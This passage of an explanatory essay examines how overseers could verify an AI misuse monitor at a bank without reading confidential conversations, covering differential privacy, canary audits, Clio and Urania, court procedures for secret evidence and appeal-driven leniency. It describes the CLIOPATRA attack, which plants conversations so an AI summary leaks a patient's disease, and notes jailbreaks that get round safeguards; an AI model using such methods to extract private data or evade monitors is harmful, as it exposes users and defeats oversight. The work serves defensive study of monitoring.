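Protecting one conversation barely reduces the accuracy of the count of the monitor's correct flags, but it does not hide a customer with 30 violations. Hiding that customer would make the count nearly useless for tracking the monitor's performance. The overseers probably could not tell if correct flags fell from 160 to 100 the next month.

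The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest contribution the program allows, so someone has to cap contributions. Cheu and colleagues explain that a low cap biases the total, while a high one adds unnecessary noise. Google's system sets the cap near the 83rd percentile of what people contribute and trims anything above it. That seems reasonable for studying how people use an app, but for a misuse monitor, the heaviest contributors may be the ones that matter. If one customer were responsible for 120 of 160 violations, a cap of 50 would reduce the total to 90 before the program added any noise.

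If a monitor reads conversations together, deleting one conversation could change its decisions about several others, so Δ for one conversation would no longer be 1. Under Google's planned method for combining several uploads from one person, no protected unit's data may influence the processing of another's. To follow this rule while looking for slow attacks, a provider would have to protect whole accounts or customers, which requires more noise.

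A data holder could also use noise as an excuse for false results. A bank with 160 violations could report 20 and blame the difference on chance. Google's system prevents this by adding the noise inside secure enclaves, using public code and values of ε and δ that the phone approves before it uploads data. Overseers could require the bank to add noise in the same way.

### Using up the allowance

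When a program publishes several results about the same record, their epsilons add up. Suppose the provider reports every week, each customer may contribute up to 50 conversations a week, and each report has ε = 1. Over a year, a customer's total ε is 52, which gives no meaningful protection. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require an ε of 1/52 for each report, which would raise the typical noise from 71 to about 3,700, on a count of around 160. Under more refined calculations, which accept a small δ, the total still grows, but more slowly.

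The provider would not face this problem if it protected only single conversations and each weekly report covered only that week's conversations. Each conversation would then count towards one report, and Liu and colleagues note that results about separate sets of records do not add up in this way. If each weekly report covered the previous 30 days instead, the same conversation would count towards four or five reports.

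Someone has to keep track of the total, and the provider has a reason not to. Google gives the job to the enclave service that holds the decryption keys. The service records how often each upload has counted towards a published result, and withholds the key to any result that would exceed the limit. An operator who restarted the service to erase its records would also destroy the keys to the uploaded data.

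### Why small customers' violations stay hidden

Suppose a small accounting firm has one harmful conversation, and the overseers want a published report to reveal it. If δ is zero, the definition requires that

chance of an alarm if the violation exists ≤ e^ε × chance of an alarm if it does not

If the overseers accept a false alarm rate of 1%, a report with ε = 1 can reveal the violation at most 2.7% of the time. Revealing it 80% of the time would require an ε of at least 4.4. This limit is unavoidable because no program can both hide whether the conversation exists and report it reliably.

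The report can also miss a new kind of attack. When nobody has listed the categories in advance, a category's name can itself reveal private information, so the program publishes only the categories that pass a threshold. The formula Urania uses sets this threshold at 11 conversations for ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, if each conversation belongs to one category. An attack that occurred in three conversations would almost never appear in the report.

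Differential privacy suits totals across many customers, such as the number of false alarms in each language, but not alerts, which are useful because they give information about a particular account.

### Testing a privacy claim

A proof of differential privacy applies to a method as described, but the program that implements it may contain a mistake, such as adding too little noise. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that the proof gives an upper bound on ε, while an audit measures a lower bound. If the proof gives an upper bound of 1 and the audit finds a lower bound of 2, either the proof or the program is wrong.

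The auditor starts with a marked record, which engineers call a canary. For the provider's monthly report, it could be an invented customer with 50 unusual conversations. The auditor runs the reporting program many times with the canary and many times without it, and tries to tell from each report whether it was there. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which applies the method to whole users instead of single records, gives the formula

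ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

TPR is the share of runs with the canary in which the auditor detects it, and FPR is the share of runs without it in which the auditor wrongly reports it. Suppose the auditor detects it in 120 of 200 runs, raises a false alarm in 10 of 200, and δ is negligible. The estimate of ε is then ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5. To account for chance, the auditor uses the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false alarm rate, which gives 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.8. A second version of the formula uses how often the auditor correctly and incorrectly reports that the canary was absent, and the auditor reports the larger of the two bounds.

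This takes hundreds of runs, which is affordable for a monthly count but not for training a large AI model, the use that most of this research has in mind. Steinke and colleagues' method needs only one run:

1. The auditor prepares several hundred canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The system runs once on the real data and the chosen canaries.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score for how strongly the output suggests that the system used it.
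4. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The number of correct guesses gives the lower bound.

If ε is 1 and δ is zero, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. An auditor who gets 75 out of 100 right can conclude only that ε is at least about 0.7. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least about 3.5, so a system with a true ε of 20 would look far more private than it is. The method also needs an output detailed enough to show traces of many canaries separately. It might work on a report with hundreds of categories, but it would not work on a single total, where all the canaries add to the same number.

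Later research has tried to get more from one run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) acknowledges that a single run can give a looser bound than many runs, and designs canaries that are easier to detect. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) finds that the result depends heavily on the choice of canaries, and selects them by estimating each one's influence on the model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that the scores approach a normal distribution, then uses a statistical model of them instead of guesses.

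The main limitation is still that a low bound may only mean that the auditor chose poor canaries. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) audited a system using 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries. The paper's defence filtered out about 75% of them, and the measured bound fell sharply. The filter may well protect odd records, but the drop in the bound is little evidence about the privacy of ordinary records that pass through it. An auditor of a bank's reports should therefore use both strange canaries and ones that resemble real customers.

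### Summaries written by an AI

Counts do not tell engineers what kind of mistake a monitor makes. Clio, a tool that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, describes what groups of conversations have in common without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted to do, and leaves out private details.
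2. A program groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Claude rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the system discards those that could identify someone.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, and 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. They also had an AI model check each stage of an analysis of 5,000 real conversations for private information. It found some in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the answers and none of the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

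Clio can also help find a monitor's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average score in each group with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. Groups where the two disagreed pointed to likely errors. The classifiers raised false alarms about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An engineer could act on these descriptions without seeing a conversation. But the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that Claude shares with the classifiers.

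Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic's safety staff use it to investigate abuse, they switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. They can also trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised employees can see those results. Clio's reassuring privacy figures do not apply to this use, which is the closest to monitoring.

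In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with the tool, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on public chats, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's guidance warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. Overseers who asked what the monitor missed in each conversation would likewise be told of misses that never happened, so they should let Claude answer that nothing was notable.

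### An attack on Clio

Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success in *CLIOPATRA* by adding their own conversations. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 public chats plus an invented patient's medical conversation. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker planted conversations meant to be grouped with the patient's, so that the group's published description would reveal the disease.

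The headline result, that the attack extracted the disease with near certainty from up to 65% of the conversations, came from Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the most successful version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for an AI that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone. A more cautious version of the attack guessed for only 17% of patients and was right every time. With 100,000 chats in the system and five known symptoms, it still exposed 2% of patients, again without a mistake.

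Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions, across four families of models, from which they had extracted the disease. The check caught none of them and gave more than half of them a perfect score, often because they contained no names or places. This result weakens the evidence from the earlier test, in which an AI found no private information in the final descriptions, because that test relied on the same kind of judge.

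Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know the study's question or dates in advance and the conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could know these details, and that the Imperial College audit did not consider such an attacker. Anthropic's argument seems fair for occasional studies of its public chatbot. It would be much weaker if overseers ran a tool like Clio every week on all of one bank's conversations, because a bank employee could plant conversations without worrying about dates or sampling.

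### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, is a version of Clio with differential privacy. It groups conversations using a noisy method and adds noise to the size of each group. An AI then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another AI writes each group's description from only the most common keywords, so it never sees a conversation. The total ε, which bounds the privacy loss, is the sum of the ε used in each step. The privacy guarantee holds even if the AI models ignore their instructions.

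Liu and colleagues compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio on the same public chats:

| Total ε, including keyword selection | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found | How often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

Even an ε of 5 is a weak privacy guarantee, and at that level the number of topic groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The lost topics may well be the rare ones that overseers care about most. The AI judge's preference is not very reassuring, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored their summaries separately. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Urania's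 label would not help an engineer find out why a monitor fails in Russian.

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was among 100 invented ones. Their test scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The test barely worked on either system, and with 200 runs, such a small difference between them could be chance. The later attack on Clio succeeded, so a failed attempt to find leaks is weak evidence that there are none.

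Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using the list of diseases as Urania's keywords to make the test as hard as possible. Against Clio, every disease the attack named in this comparison was correct. Against Urania, 58% to 100% were correct with ε = 50, depending on the AI models used, and 15% to 51% with ε = 25. An ε of 25 offers almost no protection in theory, so the noise helped more in practice than the formal guarantee suggests. But the guarantee is for a single conversation, so someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations has weaker protection.

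Google has continued to use Urania, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to prompts for image generators. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer system and compares it with Urania and other methods that have strict guarantees. The comparison leaves out many other methods because most cannot guarantee differential privacy at every stage.

Google's other system, provably private insights, handles simpler questions. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use on transcripts from the Recorder app on Pixel phones, for users who have agreed to share them. The phone encrypts and uploads each transcript. Inside an enclave, a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns it to a topic such as a business meeting or a note to self. The system then adds noise to the number of transcripts in each topic and releases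 only the noisy totals. Developers can change the model's question freely, because the noise protects people even from a question designed to single one of them out.

A bank could count its monitor's false alarms by category in the same way, with an AI in the enclave judging each flag. Lagzdin and Ramage do not report how often Gemma picks the right topic, and noise does not correct its mistakes, so the bank would have to test the AI on labelled conversations first. Google's design also does not yet prevent leaks through side channels.

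The two accounts of the system differ on what it protects. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder results as having an ε of 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. If someone's phone made ten uploads for the same analysis, that person's total ε could reach 10. Before relying on a published ε, overseers should find out whether it covers a conversation, an upload or a customer, and over what period.

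## Appointing trusted people to see the data for everyone else

Noisy totals cannot settle a dispute about one conversation. If a bank employee insists a flag is wrong, or a hacked company believes the attacker used the bank's account, somebody has to read the text. Courts have long faced this problem when deciding cases on evidence that one side may not see. They usually rely on a cleared reviewer, a person authorised to read the confidential material and report on it to those who are not.

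### Private inspection by a judge

In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the material alone. American courts can do this when a government agency refuses to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. The requester usually receives a list describing each withheld document and the agency's reason for withholding it. The requester argues from the list, and the judge can read the documents to check the reasons. If the requester loses, an appeals court can read the same sealed documents.

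In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge may read documents that a client claims are privileged to check whether they show the client using a lawyer's help to commit a crime. Anyone who wants a judge to do this must first offer some evidence that the documents may show such use, and must find that evidence without seeing them.

Private inspection would suit a dispute over a few of the bank's conversations. An arbitrator could read 40 contested flags in an afternoon, but not the 998,840 conversations that the monitor let through. Also, only the side that had read a conversation would explain it to the arbitrator.

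### Substitutes for classified evidence

In American criminal trials, a judge can let the government replace secret evidence with something less revealing. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to stop defendants from escaping trial by threatening to reveal secrets in court. It works in stages:

1. Prosecutors who would have to give the defence a classified document can show it to the judge privately. The judge may let them remove the secret parts, hand over a summary, or formally admit the facts that the document would tend to prove.
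2. A defendant who wants to use classified information at trial must give notice. The judge decides in a closed hearing which of it is relevant.
3. Prosecutors can offer a substitute for the relevant information. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to present a defence.
4. If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the defendant may not reveal the information. The judge can then dismiss some or all of the charges, or decide the disputed issue against the government.

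The government can appeal a disclosure order immediately, while a defendant generally has to wait until after a conviction. Defence lawyers with security clearances often read material that their clients can't. But at the first stage they too may see only the substitute, so they can't tell the judge what a summary has left out.

The last stage penalizes the side that insists on secrecy. A monitoring contract could copy this rule. If the bank refused to let a reviewer read a conversation chosen for the audit, the overseers would count that conversation as a miss, so the bank would gain nothing by withholding embarrassing ones.

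### Special advocates

UK courts go further and appoint a lawyer to represent the excluded person's interests. In a closed material procedure, the government shows secret evidence to the judge and to this security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate. The excluded person and their ordinary lawyers attend only the open part of the case. Judges may give two judgments, one of them secret.

Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, describes how the system came to depend on the special advocates' independence. The attorney general's office appoints them and also advises the ministers on the other side, so in the early 2000s some terrorism suspects refused to deal with their advocates. Since a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the excluded person has almost always chosen the advocate from a list of cleared lawyers.

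The advocate can challenge the secret evidence, question witnesses in the closed hearing and ask the judge to order more disclosure. If the judge decides that fairness requires the government to disclose something, the government has to disclose it, make a concession or give up the case. A party can also ask the court to end the closed procedure. In the year to June 2025, ministers applied to use the procedure in 12 cases and nobody applied to end it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

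Secret evidence sometimes helps people who are challenging the government. Parliament extended the procedure to ordinary civil cases in 2013 and required a review of how it worked. Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, presented his review in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He gives the example of a group that challenged British arms exports to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Its success depended on closed material that would have stayed out of the case without the procedure.

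### The duty to give the gist

A special advocate can do little for someone who has no idea what the accusation is. British judges once accepted that some secret evidence was so strong that nobody could answer it, so disclosing it would make no difference. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that reasoning in *A v United Kingdom* in February 2009. According to the blog NZ Criminal Law (2009), the court required the government to disclose enough for the person to give effective instructions in reply to the allegations.

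In June 2009, nine judges of the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. Their decision, summarised in The Times' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), requires the government to tell the suspect enough to instruct the special advocate. This disclosure, which lawyers call the gist, can leave out sources and documents but must contain something the suspect can answer.

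The rule did not lead the government to disclose much voluntarily. Worthington's *Control Orders* (2010) reproduces evidence that special advocates gave to a parliamentary committee eight months later. One said the government still seemed to treat all its secret material as necessary and wait for the courts to decide what it had to disclose.

The gist rule is a useful test for alert records. An alert containing only "cyberattack, high severity" would fail it, because an accused employee could only deny the charge. Suppose the employee learned instead that on 9 October someone using their account had asked how to switch off the bank's security software. They might reply that they were on leave that day, which would suggest a stolen key, or that they were running an authorised test. They could give either answer without seeing the monitor's instructions or anyone else's conversations.

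### What special advocates say about the work

The main complaint is that special advocates cannot communicate freely. The UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), its reply to Ouseley's review, confirms that once they have read the secret material, they need permission to consult the excluded person or their ordinary lawyers further. The ordinary lawyers can keep sending them information, but the advocates cannot freely ask questions the secret evidence raises. In the bank's case, an advocate might read the alert and want to ask the employee about a particular server, but the server's name could be secret.

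Government officials check each message an advocate wants to send. The advocates told Ouseley that even routine procedural requests often took longer than the 24 hours a minister had promised to aim for, and that replies could come after a deadline had passed. Officials also refused messages that hinted at the strength of the secret evidence, and they refused those that were optimistic about the excluded person's case more often than pessimistic ones. A claimant who hears mostly bad news may settle for too little. A bank that vetted its reviewer's reports could distort them in the same way, by passing the reassuring ones and objecting to the rest on grounds of confidentiality.

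Special advocates also lack expert help. They have the power to call witnesses, but they told Ouseley it was largely illusory, and they had used it only in the cases of three claimants, K, A and B. Lacking expert help would be a serious handicap in checking an AI monitor. A lawyer who can't tell whether a script is malware needs an engineer who is also allowed to read it, and the bank would have to clear that engineer in advance.

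Special advocates also had poor practical support. Their training stopped almost entirely between 2013 and 2018. They had no searchable record of earlier secret judgments, although ministers had promised one. The courts did set up a library of these judgments, but Ouseley found that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

Ouseley nevertheless concluded that the procedure was doing what Parliament intended, because it let courts decide cases they could not otherwise have tried. That is a fairly low standard, and Ouseley's remit excluded the question of whether Parliament should have created the procedure at all. The most urgent of the review's 20 recommendations concerned support for the advocates.

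The government replied 18 months later. It agreed to seven changes to court procedure and promised two databases of secret judgments. It refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that they would contribute little and might reveal secrets. Ouseley had considered that risk and still thought advocates should be able to correct a one-sided account of the secret evidence. The refusal matters because most damages claims end in settlement, and none of those in the review had reached a contested trial.

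Some special advocates have stopped accepting the work. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, made returning conditional on the reforms. According to Lexis+, the committee that writes the court rules was still working through the reforms in October 2025, when it approved a new rule on statements of the special advocate's position.

The advocates needed official clearance even to publish their complaints. Thirty-three of them, who together had worked on every case under the 2013 law, wrote a joint submission to the review. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), clearance for publication took 16 days and came less than a week before the deadline for evidence. Officials also objected to the advocates taking part in wider public discussion. An agreement with a cleared reviewer should therefore specify what the reviewer may publish about the process itself, such as refused requests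 and missing records.

### Keeping the reviewer's support independent

In January 2026, government staff opened a special advocate's safe and took files from it. The advocate, Rachel Toney, represented a Guantánamo Bay detainee who accuses British intelligence agencies of complicity in his torture. Toney had kept secret papers from an earlier, similar case and was using them in closed hearings to argue for wider disclosure. The government's lawyers were at those hearings and did not object.

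The Secret Intelligence Service then pressed for the papers. Toney asked to keep them until the next hearing and mentioned possibly applying to the judge. Lawyers at the intelligence agencies discussed reporting Toney to a vetting officer or a professional regulator. On January 20, three government employees went to Toney's office about an hour after telling Toney that they would collect the papers. Toney was out and had emailed to object to the removal of any notes, but the employees had set out before the email arrived. They took the files and deleted a folder from Toney's secure laptop. One of the employees was on the legal team defending the government in the detainee's case.

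Chamberlain, the judge in that case, found that the collection was not unlawful and that the agencies had not acted for an improper purpose. The staff sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, no opposing lawyer read them, and Toney got them back after a hearing in February. But Chamberlain called it "glaringly inappropriate" that a member of the opposing team was present. The special advocates' support office is meant to be independent, but its staff work for the government department that defends these cases. In 2011 the Supreme Court had seen no reason to doubt that the office was kept separate. Chamberlain found that the office should have resisted the collection much more firmly, and said that only its own staff should collect an advocate's material in future.

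The bank's reviewer would need similar protection. Neither the bank nor Anthropic should be able to open or delete the reviewer's notes, even if the notes are stored on a computer it owns. If a document has to be moved somewhere safer, someone who answers to the reviewer should move it.

Chamberlain also ruled that special advocates may not use secret documents from one case in another without permission from the court or from whoever supplied them. An equivalent rule for people reviewing a monitor would protect each customer, but a reviewer who found the same false alarm at two banks could not point out the pattern. A contract could let the reviewer report general descriptions of errors, such as "flags password-reset instructions in Portuguese", without sharing the conversations.

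### Teams that filter privileged papers

When agents seize a lawyer's files, American prosecutors use a filter team, made up of government employees who are not working on the investigation, to separate privileged papers from the rest. The prosecutors receive only what the team releases. The lawyer may get a chance to object before the release, depending on the rules for the particular search.

In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit stopped one such review. Agents investigating a Baltimore lawyer had seized a lot of the law firm's email. By the firm's count, about 99.8% of the lawyer's 52,000 emails neither involved nor mentioned the client whose affairs had led to the search. A magistrate judge had approved the filter team before anyone knew what the agents would seize, and without hearing from the firm.

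The appeals court objected that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, and that the government has an interest in the answer. The approved procedure also let non-lawyers on the team classify papers as unprivileged and send them to the prosecutors without the firm's agreement or a court order. A mistake would be hard to undo, because prosecutors could not forget a privileged document they had read. The court gave the task to the magistrate judge instead.

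If a bank's own staff removed privileged conversations before an outside reviewer drew a sample, they might be tempted to remove embarrassing ones too. It would be safer for the reviewer to draw the sample first and for an independent lawyer to then check each claim of privilege. The overseers would learn how many conversations the bank had withheld and how many of its claims the lawyer had rejected.

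### Advisers to the surveillance court and errors in daily use

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has been able to call on a panel of outside advisers with security clearances. A judge appoints one when a case raises a new or important legal question, unless the judge considers the appointment inappropriate. The adviser can read the government's application and argue for privacy or explain the technology. The people under surveillance usually never learn of the case. The adviser has no right to appeal, although the court can refer a legal question to a higher court.

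Advisers can improve the rules, but they don't watch how officials follow them. In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general compared a sample of FBI surveillance applications with the files that were supposed to support every factual statement in them. The FBI could not find four of the 29 files. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about 20 each. The department later judged very few of these problems serious enough to matter. A judge or adviser who read only the application could not have noticed them, because the supporting documents were in the FBI's files.

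Later checks of search records found a larger problem. A court opinion the government published in 2023 reported more than 278,000 FBI searches of surveillance data that broke the rules. One cause was software that included this data in an agent's search unless the agent chose to leave it out. The FBI reversed that setting in 2021.

A cleared reviewer of the bank's monitor would therefore need to see the policy and the records of who ran which search and what happened next. Reading the policy alone would not reveal a default setting that made the monitor search too much.

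### Inspectors with standing access

The Dutch intelligence oversight committee (CTIVD) can inspect the intelligence services' systems, including those that filter and analyse data automatically, and the services' staff must answer its questions. The committee publishes reports and puts details that must stay secret in classified annexes.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained to the committee that the services were keeping bulk datasets for too long. The group could not see the data, but the committee's complaints division could. In 2022 the division upheld the complaint and issued a binding order to delete five datasets. A complaint like this needs only a reason for suspicion, which an outsider can provide more easily than evidence about particular records.

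The committee must decide whether the services acted lawfully, but it does not have to measure how often a filter is wrong. An inspector of the bank's monitor would have to do both.

### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC gives technology companies a list of hashes of known child abuse images and videos to search for. In 2023 the outsourcing company Concentrix audited the list for free, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. It was the first audit of any such list.

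Concentrix (2024) describes the procedure. Nine moderators passed background checks and worked at NCMEC's secure site in Rochester, New York. Over eight weeks, they compared every file behind the list with the federal definition of child pornography. There were 213,037 images and 325,885 videos, and each received two independent reviews. The moderators confirmed 99.99% of them and identified 59 exceptions:

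- 50 did not meet the definition.
- Five were cartoons or animations that sexually exploited a child but fell outside the definition.
- Two were damaged videos that would not play.
- Two showed sexual content, but the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child.

NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

This is direct evidence on whether a secret list contains images that don't belong there, the question Apple's critics raised in 2021. About one file in 9,100 was an exception. However, Concentrix does not describe what the 50 files outside the definition showed, and someone worried about political images would most want to know that.

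The pace of the reviews also leaves some doubt. Nine people completed more than a million reviews in eight weeks. Concentrix reports that they spent 40% to 65% of their working time reviewing, which in a 40-hour week would allow about four to six seconds per file. That may be enough to recognise most abuse images, but 60% of the files were videos, which can't be watched through in that time.

The audit measured only wrong entries, so it could not show how many known abuse images were missing from the list, or whether companies' software matched the listed ones correctly. It also covered the list as it stood in late 2023, and NCMEC continues to add files. Even so, the public has a number based on people looking at every item, which is rare for confidential data. The bank could do the same with its 1,160 flags, which one person could read in about 19 hours at a minute each.

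### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outsiders standing access too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluation group METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The assessors that OpenAI announced in November also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

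METR had already drawn on confidential material from Anthropic for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026): a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

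If the bank has chosen fully automated review, neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors can see its conversations. Evaluators inside either company might be able to examine the monitor's instructions, its test results and the record of changes to it. That would help them establish which monitor runs and what it looks for. To learn how many attacks it misses at the bank, they would need the bank to give them access too.

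Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year might hesitate to publish a damaging finding, even if the publication agreement allows it.

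### Two advocates for the bank's conversations

Employees and clients whose conversations the bank's monitor reads worry about false flags and searches beyond the agreed scope, while possible victims of an attack worry about what it misses. One reviewer would have to weigh these interests in private, so the overseers could appoint two special advocates instead.

| | Advocate for the people screened | Advocate for possible victims |
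|---|---|---|
| What they need to see | All 1,160 flagged conversations, the monitor's instructions, and the record of searches and of action against accounts | A sample of the unflagged conversations, the 160 correct flags, and the record of what the bank did about each |
| What they ask | Did the monitor stay within its scope? Are the 1,000 false flags concentrated on one language, department or group? Could the accused employee answer? | Which kinds of attack got through? Did the bank dismiss any real alerts? How long did it take to act? |
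| What they report to the overseers | The number of false flags by type, and any search outside the agreed scope | A range for recall, the share of correct alerts that led to action, and the typical delay |
| What they tell the people they represent | The gist of an accusation | A warning, if someone is in danger |

The first advocate has the easier job, because flagged conversations are few and the employees can explain what they were doing. The second has to look for about 40 misses among nearly a million conversations, with no obvious client to ask. Before reading anything at the bank, this advocate could collect dates, stolen file names and internet addresses from companies that had reported attacks. A program could then search for related conversations, so the advocate would not have to rely on the sample alone.

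Both advocates would also need to ask questions after reading. The bank should not decide which questions they may send, since that would repeat the main fault of the British system. The contract could list permitted questions, such as whether an employee was working on a certain day, and name an independent arbitrator to rule on any others within 24 hours. If a warning could prevent serious harm, the advocate should be able to send an agreed standard message at once.

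The overseers could use the advocates' disagreements to estimate a range for the monitor's precision. Suppose both advocates read all the flagged conversations and agree that 140 are real violations and 960 are harmless, but dispute the other 60. The monitor's precision must be between 12% and 17%, unless both advocates have made the same mistake. The arbitrator would have to read only the 60 disputed conversations to narrow the range, and the overseers would receive counts without any text.

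The arrangement would add at least three readers, plus any engineers or translators they needed. A bank that chose fully automated review to keep people from seeing its data might refuse. It would probably be easier to persuade if it could pick one advocate from an approved list and require both advocates to read the data on its premises. But the bank should not choose the advocate for possible victims, because that advocate may have to report that the bank ignored an alert. If the bank pays for both advocates, it should pay through a body that it cannot threaten with the loss of the contract.

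Even the advocates might have to exclude privileged conversations from their review unless the client agreed or a court protected the privilege, and they would have to leave suspected child abuse images to an organisation such as NCMEC.

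## Correcting a monitor without reading its mistakes

Suppose the advocate for possible victims reports that the bank's monitor missed 40 attacks. An engineer at the provider then has to find out why, change the monitor and deploy the new version, without reading any of the 40 conversations.

### How errors come to light

People who are wrongly flagged by a monitor usually complain. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that users can appeal when the company acts against them, and that the company may reassess the case using any information they add. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses its decision in that case, but this does not change the monitor.

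Nobody appeals a missed attack, because the attacker has no reason to and the victim may be another company that has never heard of the monitor. Overseers learn of misses when investigators trace an incident back to the bank's account, when the monitor fails to flag a planted case, or when a second monitor flags something the first one let through.

In 2025, Anthropic listed further ways it finds jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It runs more powerful classifiers offline, rewards outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets. The rewards and the contractors would suit a monitor whose inputs the overseers can't see, because an engineer can try a reported technique on the monitor without using customer data. But they mostly find techniques that people share or sell, so they could miss an attacker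 who keeps quiet.

### How appeals make a monitor too lenient

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 false alarms in the running example lead to successful appeals. The provider responds by raising the score at which the monitor flags a conversation, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 400 |
| Successful appeals | 300 | 120 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 110 |
| Missed violations | 40 | 90 |
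| Precision | 14% | 22% |
| Recall | 80% | 55% |

The provider sees successful appeals fall by 60%, and the bank's analysts see precision rise. Nobody complains about the 50 additional misses. The analysts might notice 50 fewer correct flags, but they could easily conclude that there were fewer attacks that month.

Anthropic has used complaints to adjust its safeguards. In a June 2026 statement to users, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said it was tuning its biology and cyber classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests. It asked users to report mistaken flags to help with this tuning. It also warned that some safeguards would produce more false positives for a while, because making them visible had made them easier to get around. Anthropic was evidently weighing false positives against missed harmful requests, but it would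 learn mainly about false positives from users' reports.

A low-effort precaution is to rerun each changed monitor on the violations that the bank's analysts have already confirmed, if those conversations are still stored. In the example, a program would count 50 of the 160 that the new version misses. This check needs no new labels, but it cannot show whether the new version catches anything the old one missed, so the overseers would also need fresh planted cases.

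### Appeals inside the enclave

*Auditor in a box*, the prototype in which both sides sign a plan before the monitor runs, includes a way to appeal without showing anyone the data. It assumes that if a flag is wrong, some fact exists that would prove it wrong, and that the flagged party has every reason to produce that fact. If the monitor flagged a question about switching off the bank's security software, the appeal could run as follows:

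1. The flagged party has a limited time to respond.
2. It can add context, such as a work order for an authorised test. It can also propose a second question of the same kind whose answer would support its account, such as whether the same user later asked how to switch the software back on.
3. The model in the enclave judges the evidence using instructions that both sides have signed. This is meant to stop the flagged party from smuggling data out through the appeal, and the provider from using it to widen the search.
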